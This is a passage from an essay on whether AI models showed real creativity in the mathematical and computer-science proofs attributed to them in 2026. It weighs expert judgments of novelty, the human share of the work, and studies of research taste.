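People chose the problem 27 years earlier, but they seem to have contributed little to the discovery itself. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI says that its model found the proof on 16 October and that the company checked it the next day with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. GeekWeek reports that three scientists then spent ten days making the proof readable. Anthropic wrote in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October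 2026) that an internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm, also on 16 October, with no human input.

Impagliazzo told reporters that the coincidence of dates was a complete shock. When two people independently make the same discovery, as Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection, historians often infer that the ingredients were already available. That seems a reasonable inference here too. Their availability does not make the discovery trivial, since a large community of specialists also had them and had every reason to look. Neither model could have reached the answer by repeating the prevailing opinion, because most specialists believed the opposite.

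A creative idea also has to be valuable, and this one has no practical value for solving actual puzzles. Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant C were 3, the general bound would beat trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10¹²⁶ switches, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The constants they extracted from the proof make that threshold far higher. Anthropic's algorithm is also impractical. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) lowered the size at which one version starts to beat the best earlier methods from 2³³⁸⁸⁵⁸ rules to about 2⁴²⁰, or roughly 10¹²⁶. He also proves that no algorithm of the same general design could help with ordinary 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches.

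The result is very valuable as knowledge because it changed what researchers believe and gave them something to build on. Within three weeks, *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) had extended the saving from 3-SAT to a whole model of computation, an idealised machine that always guesses correctly when it has a choice. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) found that an older, weaker hypothesis from 1990 is still plausible and could replace the refuted one while preserving the usual way of proving that other problems are hard. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with an exponent as small as n^0.99, or any other power of n below 1, and the new algorithms come nowhere near that.

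### New concepts or old ones in new combinations?

Other mathematicians who looked closely at AI proofs in 2026 mostly found familiar parts. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* covers an OpenAI model's proof about unit distances, the problem of how many pairs among a given number of dots can be exactly one inch apart. Nine dots in a line give eight pairs, and nine in a square grid give twelve. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, whom OpenAI had asked to check the proof, called it the only interesting result AI had produced autonomously up to then. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the model had not invented anything fundamentally new.

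Experts reached a similar verdict on a later proof by OpenAI's Astra. Scientific American reports that the proof's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and concludes that the model's advantage was superhuman patience in fitting ideas together. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". These judgments are compatible because Boden counts combining familiar ideas as one kind of creativity.

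Sometimes a model went further than the work it started from. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved that when players who share entangled quantum particles play many copies of a game at once, their chance of winning them all falls at a polynomial rate. He left open whether it falls exponentially. As an illustration, a chance that falls as 1/n is 1% for 100 games, while one that falls as 0.9ⁿ is about 0.003%. An OpenAI model proved that the chance does fall exponentially. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts where his paper left off but gets past the limitations of his strategy. He had given the problem to GPT-5.5 a month earlier, and it had made little progress.

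The strongest candidate for a new concept is in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 along with proofs of hundreds of other results. The conjecture concerns a long list of equations that each fix the difference between two unknown numbers on a clock with p hours. Subhash Khot conjectured that when some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies even 1% is as hard as the hardest problems in a large and important class. Dana Moshkovitz of UT Austin had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On the night of the release she read the proof and texted her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson (2026) quotes her messages in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* and earlier posts. In them she describes "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and "alien craziness".

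About three weeks later, after studying the proof with Khot and other specialists, Moshkovitz announced a talk in which she called the innovation "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is a classic way of adding enough redundancy to a message that errors show up. So part of the name for something that had looked alien was already familiar. First impressions of strangeness are a poor measure of originality, since a badly written proof also looks strange, and Moshkovitz complained bitterly about the writing. But after weeks of study she still thought the proof's code was a new construction, and she had picked out smaller ingredients that she expected to be useful elsewhere. One would expect mathematicians to treat a new concept this way.

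The matrix multiplication result is harder to classify, because its answer is more striking than any concept experts have singled out in it. The method students learn for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps, and decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. *Open No More* (Fortnow 2026) lists OpenAI's method, with an exponent of 2.25, among the October results. For tables a million numbers wide, and ignoring constant factors, the step count falls from about 170 trillion to about 30 trillion. Andreas Maier reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had since proved that no method can have a lower exponent, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. As with 3-SAT, the systems found something that most of the people whose papers they had read did not believe.

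### Cleverness and search

In December 2025 Tao said he doubted that current tools could reach artificial general intelligence, but thought that "artificial general cleverness" was becoming real. By this he meant the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc methods. These methods might rely on chance, brute force or tricks from the training data, and might be impossible to interpret. Combined with strict checking, these methods could still succeed at a growing range of tasks.

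Parts of this fit the results of 2026 very well. Aaronson reports that OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems and solved about 10%, using about three hours of heavy computing for each problem it solved. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the company ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is about a century of continuous work by one agent.

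In an earlier case, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic says that Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and after a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, it found a new partial result. This search resembles the process that Donald Campbell thought produced all new ideas, in which people generate many variations and keep the few that work. A full proof of the hypothesis followed in November 2026, also with AI.

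Ideas found through extensive search can still be new. According to Campbell's theory, people also find ideas by searching, but they make fewer attempts and better guesses. A mathematician who spent three hours on each problem her colleagues had failed to solve, and solved one in ten, would be highly admired. This comparison slightly overstates the model's achievement, because mathematicians may neglect problems that are considered hard. Andrew Sutherland of MIT says in Scientific American that experts and students can spend less time on such problems, and he expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to them.

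Tao's description fits the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis less well. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof within two days of the announcement, which would have been hard if the original had been a lucky trick that nobody could interpret. Dias and Lima explained the central idea with three switches. However the model arrived at the idea, people could understand it, find its limits and extend it.

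The 90% of problems that the model failed to solve may need a different sort of idea. Aaronson notes that the greatest open problems of theoretical computer science were missing from the October results, "surely not for lack of trying". The best known is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, believes that settling it will take new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. But he says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and within five years it was finding proofs itself. He may be right about P versus NP, but people haven't settled it either, so it does not yet show a difference between people and machines.

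### How much did people help?

OpenAI reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the system generated the mathematical arguments for an earlier set of results, while the company's staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean.

The division of labour between people and AI varies, though. In early October Josh Alman and Virginia Williams published faster methods for two classic problems, including finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Aaronson writes that an Anthropic model supplied the crucial idea and that the company paid the two researchers to work out and present a version people could follow. At Google DeepMind, the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of AI agents to a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of objects called class groups.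 Radar Digital reported the result in December 2026. A mathematician's guidance can include much of the thinking, so this case is weaker evidence about what machines can do alone than the result Claude reached after Sumner's two requests.

Majdoddin is unusually clear about how he divided the work with Claude models. The models searched the literature, searched for and developed the proofs, and drafted the text. He chose the research questions, chose among the directions the models proposed, and decided on every statement. The models had many of the ideas, and he judged which were worth pursuing, so it is no longer clear in such a project that the person has the ideas and the machine does the routine work.

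### Tests of creativity and of research taste

Famous proofs are a biased sample because failures are rarely reported. Controlled comparisons avoid this problem. Koivisto and Grassini (2023) asked 256 people and three chatbots to think of unusual uses for everyday objects such as a rope and a pencil, a standard creativity task in psychology. The chatbots' answers were more creative on average, partly because some people gave very poor answers, but the best human ideas were as good as the chatbots' best or better. This low-stakes test measures the potential to produce ideas, so it is weak evidence about the ability to do research.

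Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran a test closer to real research. They had specialists in language technology and a language model write research proposals on the same topics, then asked expert reviewers to rate them without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's proposals as more novel but slightly less feasible. In a follow-up the next year, 43 researchers carried out proposals assigned to them at random, each spending more than 100 hours. Once reviewers could see the results, their ratings fell much further for the model's proposals than for the human ones, and the human proposals ended up rated higher. An idea can look original on paper because nobody has yet discovered what is wrong with it. No program can immediately check a research proposal as it can a proof, so the ability to tell good ideas from merely unusual ones matters more.

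Those models were much weaker than those of late 2026, and newer evidence suggests that this judgment has improved. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests it on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The system being tested designs experiments and draws conclusions, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for everyone, so programming skill does not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts, so if the best expert used 230 hours of computer time, Opus would need about 100 to do as well. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

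Beating the best expert on each task is a demanding standard, and choosing the next experiment well is a large part of what scientists mean by taste. But there were only eight tasks, all from AI research, a field in which models have unusually strong knowledge. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the tasks, so Opus decided how to investigate each question but not which questions deserved investigating.

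### Old texts and new questions

Demis Hassabis has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This experiment could test both whether a model can do more than retrieve answers and whether it can choose its own questions. If the model succeeded, it could not have looked up the answer, provided that no later text had slipped into its training data. BACON's rediscovery of Kepler's law was a much weaker version of this test, because its makers had specified what sort of law to look for.

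The experiment has become less important as a test of whether machines can go beyond their training text. Open problems test the same ability without any need to filter old documents, as long as the solution is not already in the literature, unnoticed, as it was for the Erdős problems. The solutions to the Unique Games Conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis were not in the literature. Specialists had searched for years, and the proofs surprised the people who knew the subject best.

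An open problem, however, is a question that someone has already posed. In 1911, explaining gravity as the curvature of space and time was not a known open problem. Einstein had to notice that Newton's theory conflicted with his own theory of relativity and decide that the conflict was worth years of work. A model trained on old texts would show more if it identified the same conflict without any hint about gravity from its trainers.

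People chose the main problems behind all the well-known AI results of 2026. They proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's model worked through a list of about 4,000 problems that people had thought worth solving. The systems chose only the smaller questions along the way, such as which lemma to try or which of 650 ideas to drop. Deutsch thinks a thinker has to choose its own motives, so these systems would not meet his standard.

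The absence of questions invented by machines is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies have had little reason to ask for them. A solution to a famous problem impresses people right away, but someone has to explain why a machine's own question matters before the answer impresses them. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted says, in a statement Aaronson reprints, that mathematicians must be able to formulate their own questions and explore directions that AI companies have not selected.

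The scientists closest to the refutation disagree about how long people will keep their role in research. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi says that shaping the frontier of research remains within human capacity and creativity, but Impagliazzo expects AI to do most of the solving and leave people the checking and explaining, "until next year, when AI progresses further". He would also have preferred that a person had discovered the proof and could describe the thinking behind it, which he often finds more valuable than the solution.
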